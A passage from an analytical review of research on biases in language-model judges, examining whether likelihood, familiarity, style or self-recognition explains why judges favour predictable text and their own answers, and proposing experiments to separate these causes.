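The GPT-3.5 result is the most important problem for the hypothesis that judges reward text because it is familiar to them. If that were so, a judge's own likelihoods should normally predict its errors best. Ohi and colleagues had to use Llama2-13B's likelihoods for GPT-3.5, yet on both tasks GPT-3.5 had about twice the BiasScore of Llama2-13B, which was measured with its own likelihoods. GPT-3.5 may simply have been the more biased judge. But its result shows only that it overrated sentences that were likely under a different company's model. Short sentences, common words and standard phrasing are likely under almost any language model, and a judge could favour them even if the probability it assigns to the text played no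 part.

Correlating Llama2-13B's errors with its own likelihoods and with those of another open model could have helped to separate these explanations. If its own likelihoods predicted the errors better, that would be evidence that familiarity to the judge itself matters. If both sets of likelihoods predicted the errors equally well, the bias would seem to concern text that is predictable in general.

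### Repairing the judge with biased examples

Ohi and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by choosing the eight examples in the prompt differently. They rescaled the Likelihood and Unfairness Scores to an average of 0 and a range from −1 to 1, marked here with asterisks, and gave each text in the training data a bias rating:

$$RS(t) = |LS^*(t) + US^*(t)|$$

The rating is high when the two numbers are large and have the same sign. A very likely sentence that the judge badly overrated might have 0.8 and 0.7, which gives a rating of 1.5. If the judge had underrated it by as much, the numbers would be 0.8 and −0.7, and the rating would be only 0.1. Ohi's team put the eight texts with the highest ratings into the prompt along with their human scores. These examples paired likely sentences with low scores or unlikely sentences with high scores. The method is a little like Unkelbach's use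 of feedback to teach participants that easy statements were usually false.

| BiasScore | GPT-3.5, random examples | GPT-3.5, biased examples | Llama2-13B, random examples | Llama2-13B, biased examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data-to-text** | | | | |
| Text structure | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Relevance | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Fluency | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Correctness | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
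| Data coverage | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| All criteria | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| **Grammar correction** | | | | |
| Grammar | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Fluency | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| All criteria | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

On data-to-text, the new examples almost eliminated Llama2-13B's overall bias. They reduced GPT-3.5's overall bias only slightly, and its bias on fluency rose. On grammar correction, the changes were small and none was significant at the 5 per cent level. The judges' agreement with people mostly improved, so they did not become less biased merely by giving everything similar marks. GPT-3.5's overall correlation with the human scores on data-to-text rose from 0.48 to 0.58. Llama2-13B's score for the Fawkham sentence rose from 2.46 to 4.32.

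Both prompts had eight examples, so the number of examples does not explain the improvement. It may have come from showing the judge its worst mistakes. A text can only get a very high bias rating if the judge's score was far from the human one, so the new prompt contained larger corrections than the random one. Testing whether likelihood mattered would have required a third prompt with equally large mistakes unrelated to likelihood. The repair is still useful to anyone running a judge, but without that comparison the result gives little evidence about what caused the bias.

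### Summaries of news articles

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (May 2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found a similar pattern and named it familiarity bias, after Zajonc's work on exposure. They had GPT-4 rate 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles. Experts had already rated the same summaries from 1 to 5. They then averaged the perplexity of the summaries at each rating. Because GPT-4's own probabilities were unavailable, they measured perplexity with an earlier OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

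Summaries that GPT-4 rated 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.34, and those it rated 2 averaged 8.15. For summaries the experts rated 5 and 2, the averages were 6.36 and 6.80. Both rated predictable summaries higher, but the difference in perplexity was about six times as large for GPT-4. GPT-4's repeated ratings of the same summaries agreed with each other less than different people's ratings did, but this noise is unlikely to explain the larger difference, since noise would make the averages more alike.

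The two groups of averages are still hard to compare, because GPT-4 and the experts used the scale differently. On factual consistency, for example, the experts gave mostly 4s and 5s, while GPT-4 often gave low marks. If a strict judge and a lenient one rank 100 summaries identically, but the strict judge gives the top mark to 10 and the lenient one to 60, the summaries in the strict judge's top group will be better and probably more predictable.

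Stureborg and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the original articles. Summaries that GPT-4 rated 5 for coherence came from articles with an average perplexity of 6.51, and those it rated 2 came from articles with an average of 8.32. For the experts' ratings of 5 and 2, the averages were almost equal, at 7.63 and 7.67. Differences in how strictly people and models mark cannot easily explain this result. A summary's coherence should not depend on how predictable the article is, so GPT-4 may have rated some summaries higher because the article was predictable. People make a similar mistake when they judge a text more favourably because its font is easy to read. But summaries often reuse sentences from the article, so predictable articles tend to have predictable summaries, and the pattern for articles may partly reflect the one for summaries.

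### GPT-4 and its own answers

Ohi and colleagues suggested that likelihood bias might explain self-preference, because a model assigns high likelihood to its own answers. Wataoka and colleagues tested this idea with a data set of 33,000 exchanges from Chatbot Arena, a website run by Zheng's team. Visitors to the site put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Zheng's team had already compared model judges' verdicts with people's. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 per cent higher than people did, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the team concluded that they had too little data to establish a bias.

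A judge that often picks its own answers may just write good ones. To allow for this, Wataoka and colleagues borrowed a measure from research on fairness called equal opportunity. A medical test satisfies it, for instance, if it detects the same share of ill women as of ill men. In the Arena version, the voters' choice counts as the truth, and the two groups are the judge's own answers and other models' answers:

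$$\text{Bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{voters picked own}) - P(\text{judge picks other} \mid \text{voters picked other})$$

A score of zero means the judge agrees with voters equally often whether they preferred its own answer or the other one. GPT-4 gave the following verdicts on the 2,238 pairs that included one of its own answers.

| | GPT-4 picked its own answer | GPT-4 picked the other answer | Total |
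|---|---|---|---|
| Voters picked GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 | 1,960 |
| Voters picked the other answer | 160 | 118 | 278 |
| Total | 2,012 | 226 | 2,238 |

When voters preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases, or 0.945. When they preferred the other answer, it agreed in 118 of 278, or 0.425. The difference, 0.520, was the highest score among the eight judges. Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b also had clearly positive scores. Three judges, oasst-pythia-12b, dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, had negative scores, which means they tended to underrate their own answers.

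### Why a fair judge would not score zero

GPT-4 chose its own answer in 89.9 per cent of the pairs and voters chose it in 87.6 per cent, a difference of only 52 pairs. Its bias score is still high, at 0.520, largely because voters preferred GPT-4's answer so often that there were few pairs in which it could agree with them that it had lost.

Consider a judge that can tell which answer voters liked in a share *k* of the pairs. In the others it has no idea, and it picks GPT-4's answer with probability *g*. Its bias is then:

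$$\text{Bias} = (1-k)(2g-1)$$

Suppose that *k* is 0.37, and that *g* is 0.88 because the judge has learned that long, careful answers like GPT-4's usually win. The judge would agree with voters on 92.4 per cent of the pairs GPT-4 won and 44.6 per cent of those GPT-4 lost, for a bias of about 0.48. This bias doesn't require the judge to favour its own writing as such, and a model from another company could judge the same way. The formula also gives a negative bias when *g* is below a half. That may be why some of the weaker models seemed to underrate their own answers, if those answers usually lost and the models judged accordingly.

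Mistakes by the voters have a similar effect. Zheng and colleagues found that people agreed with each other a little over 80 per cent of the time. Two people who each pick the better answer nine times out of ten would agree about that often, in 82 per cent of cases. Suppose that the Arena voters were this reliable and that GPT-4's answer was really better in 2,170 of the 2,238 pairs. Voters would wrongly reject it in 217 of those and rightly reject it in 61 of the other 68, which gives the 278 losses in the data. A judge that was always right would agree with the voters on only 61 of those losses, or 22 per cent, and would have a bias of 0.78, which is higher than GPT-4's actual score.

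GPT-4 may still have favoured its own answers, but the score of 0.520 does not measure by how much. A better baseline is how the same judge treats another model's answers of similar quality. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four other studies with such a baseline and found that most of the measured self-preference disappeared. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, object that comparing a judge with people overlooks consistent differences between them, such as leniency. Leniency cancels out when a judge chooses between two answers, but a consistent preference for thorough answers would still favour a model that writes thoroughly.

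### Choices at the same difference in perplexity

To find the cause of self-preference, Wataoka and colleagues computed how predictable each answer was to the judge, given the question. For each pair, they subtracted one answer's perplexity from the other's, and they grouped pairs with similar differences into bins. In each bin, they calculated how often the judge and the voters each picked the first answer. If more predictable answers are better, both rates should rise as the first answer becomes relatively more predictable. If the judge's rate rises more steeply, the judge is giving predictability, or something that goes with it, more weight than people do.

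Four judges had steeper curves than the voters: Vicuna-13b, Vicuna-7b, Koala-13b and oasst-pythia-12b. Voters' mistakes could account for part of this. If voters pick the worse answer one time in ten, the side with the better answer in 80 per cent of a bin's pairs will win only 74 per cent of the votes, which flattens the human curve. But small models also make many mistakes, which should flatten their curves too. The steeper curves are therefore some evidence that these judges responded more strongly than people did to predictability or to something linked with it.

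Shared style is a plausible confounder. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, so text in ChatGPT's style should be predictable to it. In the Arena, answers in that style were often better, because OpenAI's models were among the strongest. Vicuna might have learned to treat the style as a sign of quality, in which case its verdicts would follow perplexity even if perplexity itself had no effect on them.

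Wataoka and colleagues then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. If judges favoured their own text for some reason other than its predictability, they should pick it more often than another model's text at the same difference in perplexity. Four of the six judges picked both kinds of text at similar rates when the difference in perplexity was the same. On average, all six judges' own answers were more predictable to them, so Wataoka's team concluded that judges prefer their own text because it is familiar. An earlier workshop version of the paper worded the cause slightly differently, attributing the bias to the lower perplexity of the models' own outputs.

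Comparing answers at equal perplexity cannot separate the effect of perplexity from the effects of properties that correlate with it. If judges reward a style that is also predictable to them, holding perplexity constant removes most of the difference in style, so the two curves would be similar even if style caused the preference. The comparison does count against the idea that judges favour their own answers solely because they recognise them, at least for these small models. It is most informative for judges that showed a self-preference, and of the four with similar curves, only Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b clearly did.

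### The models that did not fit

Stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b showed no clear tendency to prefer predictable answers. Dolly-v2-12b's result is unclear, because Wataoka's paper lists it among the models with the tendency in the main text but among the exceptions in a figure caption. Each model's verdicts also differed depending on whether the pair included its own answer. Both models may have been poor judges in general. Wataoka's team had to discard cases in which a model did not state its choice in the required format, so the remaining verdicts from the weakest models may not be typical.

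The result for oasst-pythia-12b is harder to reconcile with the explanation. The model's judgments followed perplexity more closely than voters' did, and its own answers were more predictable to it than other models' answers were. If those two facts were enough to produce self-preference, its bias score should have been positive, but it was slightly negative. Either something else in its answers made it judge them less favourably, or the score was misleading because of how often its answers lost. If the score was misleading, the perplexity explanation could still hold, but GPT-4's high bias score would also be in doubt.

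The perplexity analysis does not include GPT-4, so none of the evidence about what causes the bias comes from the judge with by far the largest measured bias. To fill this gap, Wataoka and colleagues tested newer models from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, and found that these models' choices also depended on perplexity more than human voters' did. But the Arena data contained no human votes on these models' own answers, so the test could not link their preference for predictable text to self-preference.

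Wataoka and colleagues offer a different explanation for GPT-4. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that it could not see the objects around the user before giving a list, while GPT-3.5 gave a list straight away. Voters and GPT-3.5 preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that when two answers are about equally good, an advanced model may choose the one that better follows its own policies on how to answer. GPT-4 would probably also find such an answer predictable. But if GPT-4 chooses an answer because it follows those policies, rewriting the other answer in more predictable words would not change the choice unless the new version also followed them.

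Some later writers have treated the perplexity explanation as established. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a study of feedback written by people and machines, cites Wataoka's and Stureborg's teams for the claim that model judges systematically rate predictable text higher. It uses this claim to explain why using a different model as the judge does not remove the bias. The advice to be wary of judges with similar training is sensible whether those judges find the same text predictable or favour the same style.

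Whether other remedies work depends more on why judges favour predictable text. Wataoka and colleagues suggest combining several judges and giving each less weight on texts that are predictable to it. This should help if predictability causes unfair scores. But if high perplexity means that a judge does not fully understand a text's subject, as they also suggest, the remedy would give the most weight to the judges that understood the text least.

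None of these studies changed an answer's predictability to see whether the verdict would change. Zheng and colleagues had explained in 2023 that it is hard to rewrite one model's answer in another model's style without also making it better or worse, which makes such a test difficult.

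## Same content, different wording: edits, style and repetition

Other researchers have edited the texts that judges see while trying to keep the content the same. Most were studying self-preference or general reliability, and few checked how their edits changed perplexity. Their results are good evidence about how judges respond to wording, but only indirect evidence about predictability.

### Breaking the flow of a reasoning chain

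Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a judge can read that reasoning too. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had judges mark answers as correct or incorrect with and without the reasoning. In one test on factual questions, only 23 per cent of the answers were correct. The small model Qwen3-8B accepted 58 per cent of all the answers when it was given them alone and 88 per cent when it was also given the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became stricter with the reasoning, accepting 19 per cent instead of 43. But reasoning written by the more capable DeepSeek-V3.1 made every judge more lenient, including the strong ones.

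To find out what makes reasoning persuasive, Tu and colleagues added four true but irrelevant statements to its start or end, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. In another version they made all four false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. The answers stayed the same, and 44.8 per cent of them were correct. The table gives the percentage of answers that each judge accepted.

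| Judge | Original reasoning | True statements at start | True statements at end | False statements at start | False statements at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 | 47.6 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4 | 58.0 | 81.6 | 53.2 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.0 | 74.8 | 88.8 | 71.6 | 81.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| GPT-4o | 48.6 | 18.4 | 39.2 | 23.4 | 36.2 |
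| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

True statements at the start lowered every judge's pass rate, though Llama3-8B's barely changed. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 1 per cent of the answers, so it must have rejected at least 97 per cent of the correct ones.

Tu and colleagues describe this as an effect of fluency, but the inserted sentences are fluent and instead make the reasoning less relevant and coherent. A reader who found a remark about the Earth's orbit in an argument about a music video might reasonably suspect that the writer was confused, and trust the answer less.

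It is also unclear whether the insertions made the reasoning less predictable. The first words of an irrelevant sentence are surprising, but after "The Earth orbits the Sun once every", the rest is almost certain, so four such sentences could even lower the average perplexity. Qwen3-8B's pass rate fell by 30 points when the sentences came first and by 5 when they came last, although they made up the same share of the text. A judge that responded to average perplexity would probably not show such a large difference.

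### Rewriting both answers in one style

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, changed the style of whole answers to see whether self-preference would shrink. They measured self-preference by comparing a judge with a panel of other models, whose verdicts they call gold judgments. Let δ be the difference in quality between the judge's answer and a competitor's, and *b* the judge's bias towards its own answer. The function σ turns a difference in quality into a probability of winning. Their measure, the DBG score, is:

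$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right]$$

The first term is how often the judge picks its own answer, and the second is how often an unbiased judge would pick it. Chen's team estimated the second from the combined verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. These combined verdicts agreed with human annotators 74 per cent of the time on 100 pairs of answers.

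They then had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" or "humorous" style, and removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel. With the attractive style, the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 per cent and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 3.3 to 1.4 per cent. With the humorous style, the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 8.4 to 5.9 per cent. The perplexity explanation predicts a fall like this, because neither rewritten answer is in the judge's own words, but the rewriting also removed every other trace of the judge's style.

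The rewriting may also have changed the quality of the answers. To check that it had preserved their meaning, Chen and colleagues converted one model's original and rewritten answers into numerical representations, plotted them and found that the two sets largely overlapped. Such a plot would show a change of subject, but an answer could lose a fact or gain an error without its position changing noticeably.

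A change in quality matters because the DBG score also depends on how well a model judges. If a weak model's answers deserve to win 10 per cent of comparisons but it judges at random, it will pick its own answer half the time and get a DBG score of 40 per cent without favouring itself. If DeepSeek's rewriting then improves those answers so that they deserve to win 30 per cent, the score will fall to 20 per cent, even though the model still judges at random.

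Some of the smallest judges do seem to have been guessing. Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the data from *Beyond the Surface* for cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one. In these cases, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct gave its own answer an average probability of 49.8 per cent, and it gave equally poor answers from other models almost the same probability. Gemma-2-9b-it gave its own poor answers 43.5 per cent, 22.9 points more than it gave other models' poor answers, and guessing cannot explain that difference.

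Chen's team also trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations. Llama's DBG score fell from 10.5 to 2.1 per cent, and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1 per cent. (The paper attributes the starting scores to Meta's and Alibaba's own chat versions, but it also gives different scores for those versions, so the starting scores are probably from the untuned models.) Shared training should make each model's text more predictable to the other, but it should also make their styles and standards more alike, and it may have made both models better judges.

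Chen's team compared attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token, in Llama-3.1-8B and its chat version. Both models attended more to the chat version's answers, which were generally better, but each attended more to its own answers than the other model did. They suggest that this contributes to self-preference. However, attention weights do not show whether a judge counts a passage for or against an answer, and the team did not test whether changing the weights would change the verdict.

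### Synonyms and paraphrases

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, made much smaller edits and checked their quality more carefully. Their judges compared answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages, so it was clear which answer was right. Another model replaced two words of the judge's own answer with synonyms. Thirty annotators compared 500 edited answers with the originals, and the results showed no difference in quality.

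Even so, the swaps made judges less likely to favour their own wrong answers. When the judge's own answer was wrong and its competitor's was right, Mistral-Small-24B picked the right answer 33.5 per cent of the time after the swap, up from 26.8 per cent. Kimi-K2's rate rose from 28.8 to 32.2 per cent. The same edits had much less effect when the edited answer came from another model, so a general loss of quality probably doesn't explain the result.

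The swaps replaced words the judges had chosen when writing the answers, so they probably made the answers less predictable to those judges. The change in perplexity would have been modest. If each swap cut a token's probability by a factor of 100, two swaps in a 100-token answer would raise its perplexity by about 10 per cent. Mahbub and Feng instead attribute the effect to self-recognition, a model's ability to identify its own text, which also fell after the swaps, from 76.2 to 72.9 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B.

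Another experiment by Mahbub and Feng is harder to reconcile with the perplexity explanation. They had each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. This should have made the competitor's answer more predictable to the judge and helped it win. Instead, the judges became more likely to choose their own wrong answers. Mahbub and Feng suggest that once the answers no longer differed in style, the judges chose the one they agreed with.

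The result is not decisive, because a judge that has interpreted the passage differently may assign the competitor's claim a low probability however it is worded. Mahbub and Feng set style against agreement by having the judge write an explanation for the competitor's choice and the competitor write one for the judge's. The three stronger judges moved towards the competitor's choice, which now came with their own explanation, but the two weaker judges did not. Familiar wording may therefore influence some judges even when it supports an answer they did not choose.

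Paraphrasing seems to matter less when a judge isn't assessing its own work. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Llama 4 model on paraphrased texts from several benchmarks. The models' judgments were generally more stable under paraphrasing than under changes of layout, such as extra spaces or blank lines. The worst result for paraphrasing came from student essays marked from 1 to 6, where Gemini gave the expected mark only 40 per cent of the time. That test used just ten essays, and the paper doesn't report whether the other marks were higher or lower than expected.

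*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) used a larger sample for a different task, in which judges had to find the step where a recorded attempt at a task went wrong. Another model reworded the reasoning at the faulty step in 285 records. GPT-4.1 found the step in 174 of the original records and 178 of the reworded ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 167 and 168, respectively. Given the uncertainty in these results, rewording could still have changed accuracy by a few percentage points. The results are also weak evidence about preferences, because a judge could prefer predictable prose and still find the same faulty step.

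A model that paraphrases a text is likely to change how predictable it is. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) measured the perplexity of personal stories under GPT-2 before and after newer models rewrote them. The average fell from 22.8 to 17.7 with GPT-5.4, to 20.7 with Claude Sonnet and to 21.8 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Researchers who use paraphrases to test a judge's stability may therefore be making the texts more predictable without noticing. A judge with a small preference for predictable text would then score the paraphrases slightly higher, and researchers would miss this if they only counted changed verdicts.

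### Spelling errors and dialect

Mahbub and Feng also tried using spelling errors to disguise authorship, but a judge may be right to score a misspelt answer lower. An experiment with such errors would need either instructions to ignore spelling or a criterion, such as factual accuracy, that spelling should not affect.

Dialect is a better test in principle, because a sentence in African American English can follow that dialect's grammar perfectly and still be improbable to a model that has seen little of it. *Say It Another Way* (2025) used models to produce paraphrases, including some in African American English, and had people check them. The checks were needed because one model had changed "the family with young kids" to "the family alongside young kids". However, the paraphrases were questions for testing models, and no judge graded them as answers.

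If a judge marked down a dialect version of an answer, the reason could be prejudice against the dialect's speakers. A study could test this by comparing several dialects that differ in both perplexity and social status. If the penalty followed status more closely than perplexity, predictability would be a poor explanation.

### Repeating a statement

Repetition avoids the problems of rewording. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) used repetition to test whether GPT-3 showed the illusory truth effect. The researchers wrote 100 statements, such as "London is closer to New York than to Rome", and ran the experiment with 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants.

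Each participant rated 32 statements for how true, interesting, important or cheerful they were, and then rated a second set of 32, half of which were repeated from the first. For a statement of middling plausibility, earlier exposure raised the truth rating by 0.26 points among people and 0.54 in GPT-3, on a scale from 1 to 6. The estimate for GPT-3 was uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.95. Exposure did not significantly raise the other ratings in either group.

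In both groups, the truth effect disappeared if participants had also rated the statement's truth the first time. GPT-3 may simply have copied its earlier ratings, which Griffin and colleagues included in the second prompt because it has no memory between prompts.

Copying also explains why a repeated statement becomes predictable. Names and phrases often recur within a document, so language models learn to find earlier matches to the current words and predict the same continuation. One of Griffin's statements was "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches". The number is hard to predict on first reading but easy on the second. If copying raises the typical probability of a token from 0.1 to 0.9, the sentence's perplexity falls from 10 to about 1.1. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a continuation made up of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities.

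In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested four newer models on Griffin's statements. Each model played a social media user and read five feeds of four posts, with one statement appearing in every feed. It then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The table gives the average difference in rating between repeated and new statements.

| Rating | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5-nano |
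|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.98 | +1.01 | +0.10 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Importance | +0.61 | +1.18 | −0.15 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Interest | +0.08 | +0.53 | −0.11 | −0.26 |
| Sentiment | +0.70 | +0.38 | −0.32 | −0.08 |

Showing the statement five times should have made it highly predictable to all four models, but only two rated it much truer. So low perplexity alone is not enough to raise a truth rating. Qwen's ratings rose on every scale, which resembles a general preference for familiar text. Gemma's rose most for truth and hardly at all for interest, which a general preference does not explain. All four models are small, and GPT-5-nano and Gemma 3 date from 2025, so the latest large models may behave differently.

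Even where truth ratings rose with repetition, the models may have been treating repetition as evidence rather than responding to predictability. If a report is twice as likely to appear when a claim is true as when it is false, five independent reports multiply the odds that the claim is true by 32, while five copies of one report should only double them. A model that mistakes copies for independent reports will become far too confident, even if predictability has no effect on it.

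Models seem to mistake repetition for additional evidence. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) separates the effect of repeating information from the effect of a majority of sources. Repetition could reverse a model's preference for one source over another, and instructions in the prompt did not fully prevent this. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) studies the same problem with duplicated news, where a model may count agreeing articles as separate evidence even when they share a source.

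A repeated denial could help to separate the two explanations. If a model reads "It is false that the Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches" five times, the statement's words become easy to predict, but the model also has evidence against the statement. If its truth rating still rose, copying would be the more likely cause. Repeating the claim itself in different words each time would give the same apparent support with less opportunity for copying.

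### The missing experiment

None of these experiments isolates the effect of perplexity on a model's judgments. The studies that edited answers or repeated statements did not measure the text's perplexity under the judge model, and *Voice Under Revision* measured perplexity but did not have a model judge the text.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tried to build the pairs that such an experiment needs. They wanted stories by the same model, similar in length and quality, that differed only in predictability. They generated the stories with Zephyr-7B, a small model, and measured perplexity under a different model, OLMo-2. Asking Zephyr for improbable stories did not make them less predictable, but raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often, roughly doubled the perplexity. Researchers studying search systems have varied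 temperature for the same purpose.

But the less predictable stories were often worse. In one, a character asked how a river could be missing from a map, although the river had not existed for centuries. Nik Khah and Bahreini rated four pairs without knowing which story was which. The high-temperature stories got 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, while all the ordinary ones got 5. When they instead chose pairs from Zephyr's ordinary stories, the difference in perplexity was smaller, about 19 per cent, and two of the four less predictable stories they rated were still incoherent. Neither method met the minimum quality standard they had set in advance, so they did not show the pairs to any judge.

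Short factual answers may be easier to match for content than stories, because people can check each fact. Researchers could collect many wordings of each answer from human writers and several models, and discard any that changed the meaning or read worse. They could then measure the perplexity of the remaining versions under two judges with different training, and keep pairs in which one version has lower perplexity under the first judge and the other has lower perplexity under the second. If each judge favoured the version with lower perplexity under that judge, a difference in quality could not explain both preferences.

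Each judge might still be favouring a style it had learned to associate with good answers. Researchers could test this by training a copy of one judge on unrelated documents in the other version's style, without quality ratings. They would need to check that the training made that version more predictable to the copy without making the copy a worse judge. If the copy's preferences then shifted toward that version, familiarity would be a more likely cause than a learned association with quality.

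The effect could be small, so the experiment would need many pairs. If a judge picks the more predictable version 55 per cent of the time instead of 50, the experiment needs about 800 independent pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. At 52 per cent, it needs about 4,900. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its final choices could reduce these numbers.

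## Judges and their own family's text: how much does predictability explain?

A model's own text is usually the most predictable to it, followed by text from closely related models. If predictability sways judges, they should therefore favour their own text and their family's. Wataoka and colleagues proposed predictability as the cause of self-preference, but there are other possible explanations. A judge may favour its own writing because it recognises it, or its answers may be better. It may also misjudge hard questions in general, so that when it wrongly prefers its own answer, it could have made the same mistake about any model's answer.

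Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they predict different things. If a judge is only making mistakes, it should be as generous to another model's wrong answers as to its own. If it favours text because it takes the text to be its own, falsely telling it that it wrote a text might raise the score. If predictability fully explains the preference, a judge should treat its own text like other text it finds equally predictable.

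### The case for self-recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) suggested in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model pairs of news summaries, one by the judge and one by another model or a person. In one test the judge had to pick the better summary, and in another the one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5 per cent accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse, but both exceeded 90 per cent after training on summaries of 500 articles. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear.

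Training a model to recognise its own text can change other things about it, so Panickssery and colleagues also trained copies of the models on unrelated tasks involving length, vowel counts and readability. These copies showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference. The researchers took this as evidence against simple confounders, but something common to all the training, such as a change in confidence, could have moved both scores. Both scores average the probabilities that a model gives to the two options, and training for recognition made those probabilities more extreme. A model that leans slightly towards its own summaries on both questions will lean further on both if it becomes more confident.

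The researchers acknowledged that a correlation could not prove their causal claim. Their experiment also does not show how the models recognised their own summaries. A model trained to do so could learn to choose whichever summary is easier for it to predict. Recognition would then depend on predictability, so the two explanations would be compatible.

### Better answers and hard questions

A judge that prefers its own answers may be right to do so. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025; a different group from the one behind *Beyond the Surface*) tried to separate merit from bias using maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, whose answers a computer can check. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of the same seven models. In the maths comparisons where exactly one answer was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was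 right 96.57 per cent of the times it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86 per cent of the time.

Both figures can be true because, when one of the two answers is wrong, it is rarely the strong model's. A judge whose own answer is correct in 96 of 100 such comparisons will be right 96 per cent of the time if it always picks itself. The first figure therefore mostly measures how good the model is at maths. The second looks more like bias, but a model that makes a mistake when solving a problem may repeat it when checking the solution. It would then prefer its wrong answer because it judged that answer correct. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often after reasoning at length, as one would expect if some of these choices were ordinary mistakes.

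The baseline that Roytburg and colleagues used shows how much of the apparent bias was ordinary error. For each question on which the judge's answer lost to a competitor's, they found another model's answer that had lost to the same competitor, and computed:

$$\text{excess} = P(\text{judge picks its own losing answer}) - P(\text{judge picks another model's losing answer})$$

On the maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 32.9 per cent, 4.7 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers, so it showed no self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 54.1 per cent, 20.0 points more than it gave other models', but this estimate is based on only 20 wrong answers.

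The baseline reduced measured self-preference by 89.6 per cent on average. This figure is a reduction in the size of self-preference, although Roytburg and colleagues' summary for general readers describes it as a share of reported instances. Self-preference remained statistically significant in 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset. In those 28, the excess averaged about 10 percentage points and the reduction about 75 per cent. The overall average is higher partly because it counts a judge that was harsher on itself than on others as a reduction of more than 100 per cent.

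Predictability, recognition or shared style could therefore explain the remaining excess of about 10 points in about half of the combinations. The excess tended to be greater in larger models. Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce it and seemed to increase it in Qwen models. The improvement Chen and colleagues found may have come mostly from correcting ordinary mistakes.

The baseline tests only whether a judge treats its own answers differently from others' answers. If judges favour predictable wrong answers, such as common misconceptions, no matter who wrote them, both probabilities rise and the subtraction hides the effect. The result limits how far predictability can explain self-preference, but predictability could still contribute to judges' errors in general.

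### Four judges on the same answers

In September 2026, Awuni and colleagues published the most direct attempt so far to relate predictability to family preference. They used four families of open models from 2024: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 prompts, giving six pairs of answers per prompt. A judge from each family compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge assessed its own answers. If a judge changed its choice when the order changed, the pair counted as a tie.

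An obvious test for bias is whether the Qwen judge prefers Qwen answers to those of other families, which the last column of the table shows. The column before it shows how different judges treat the same family's answers. Support is the percentage of comparisons that a family won, with ties counting as half.

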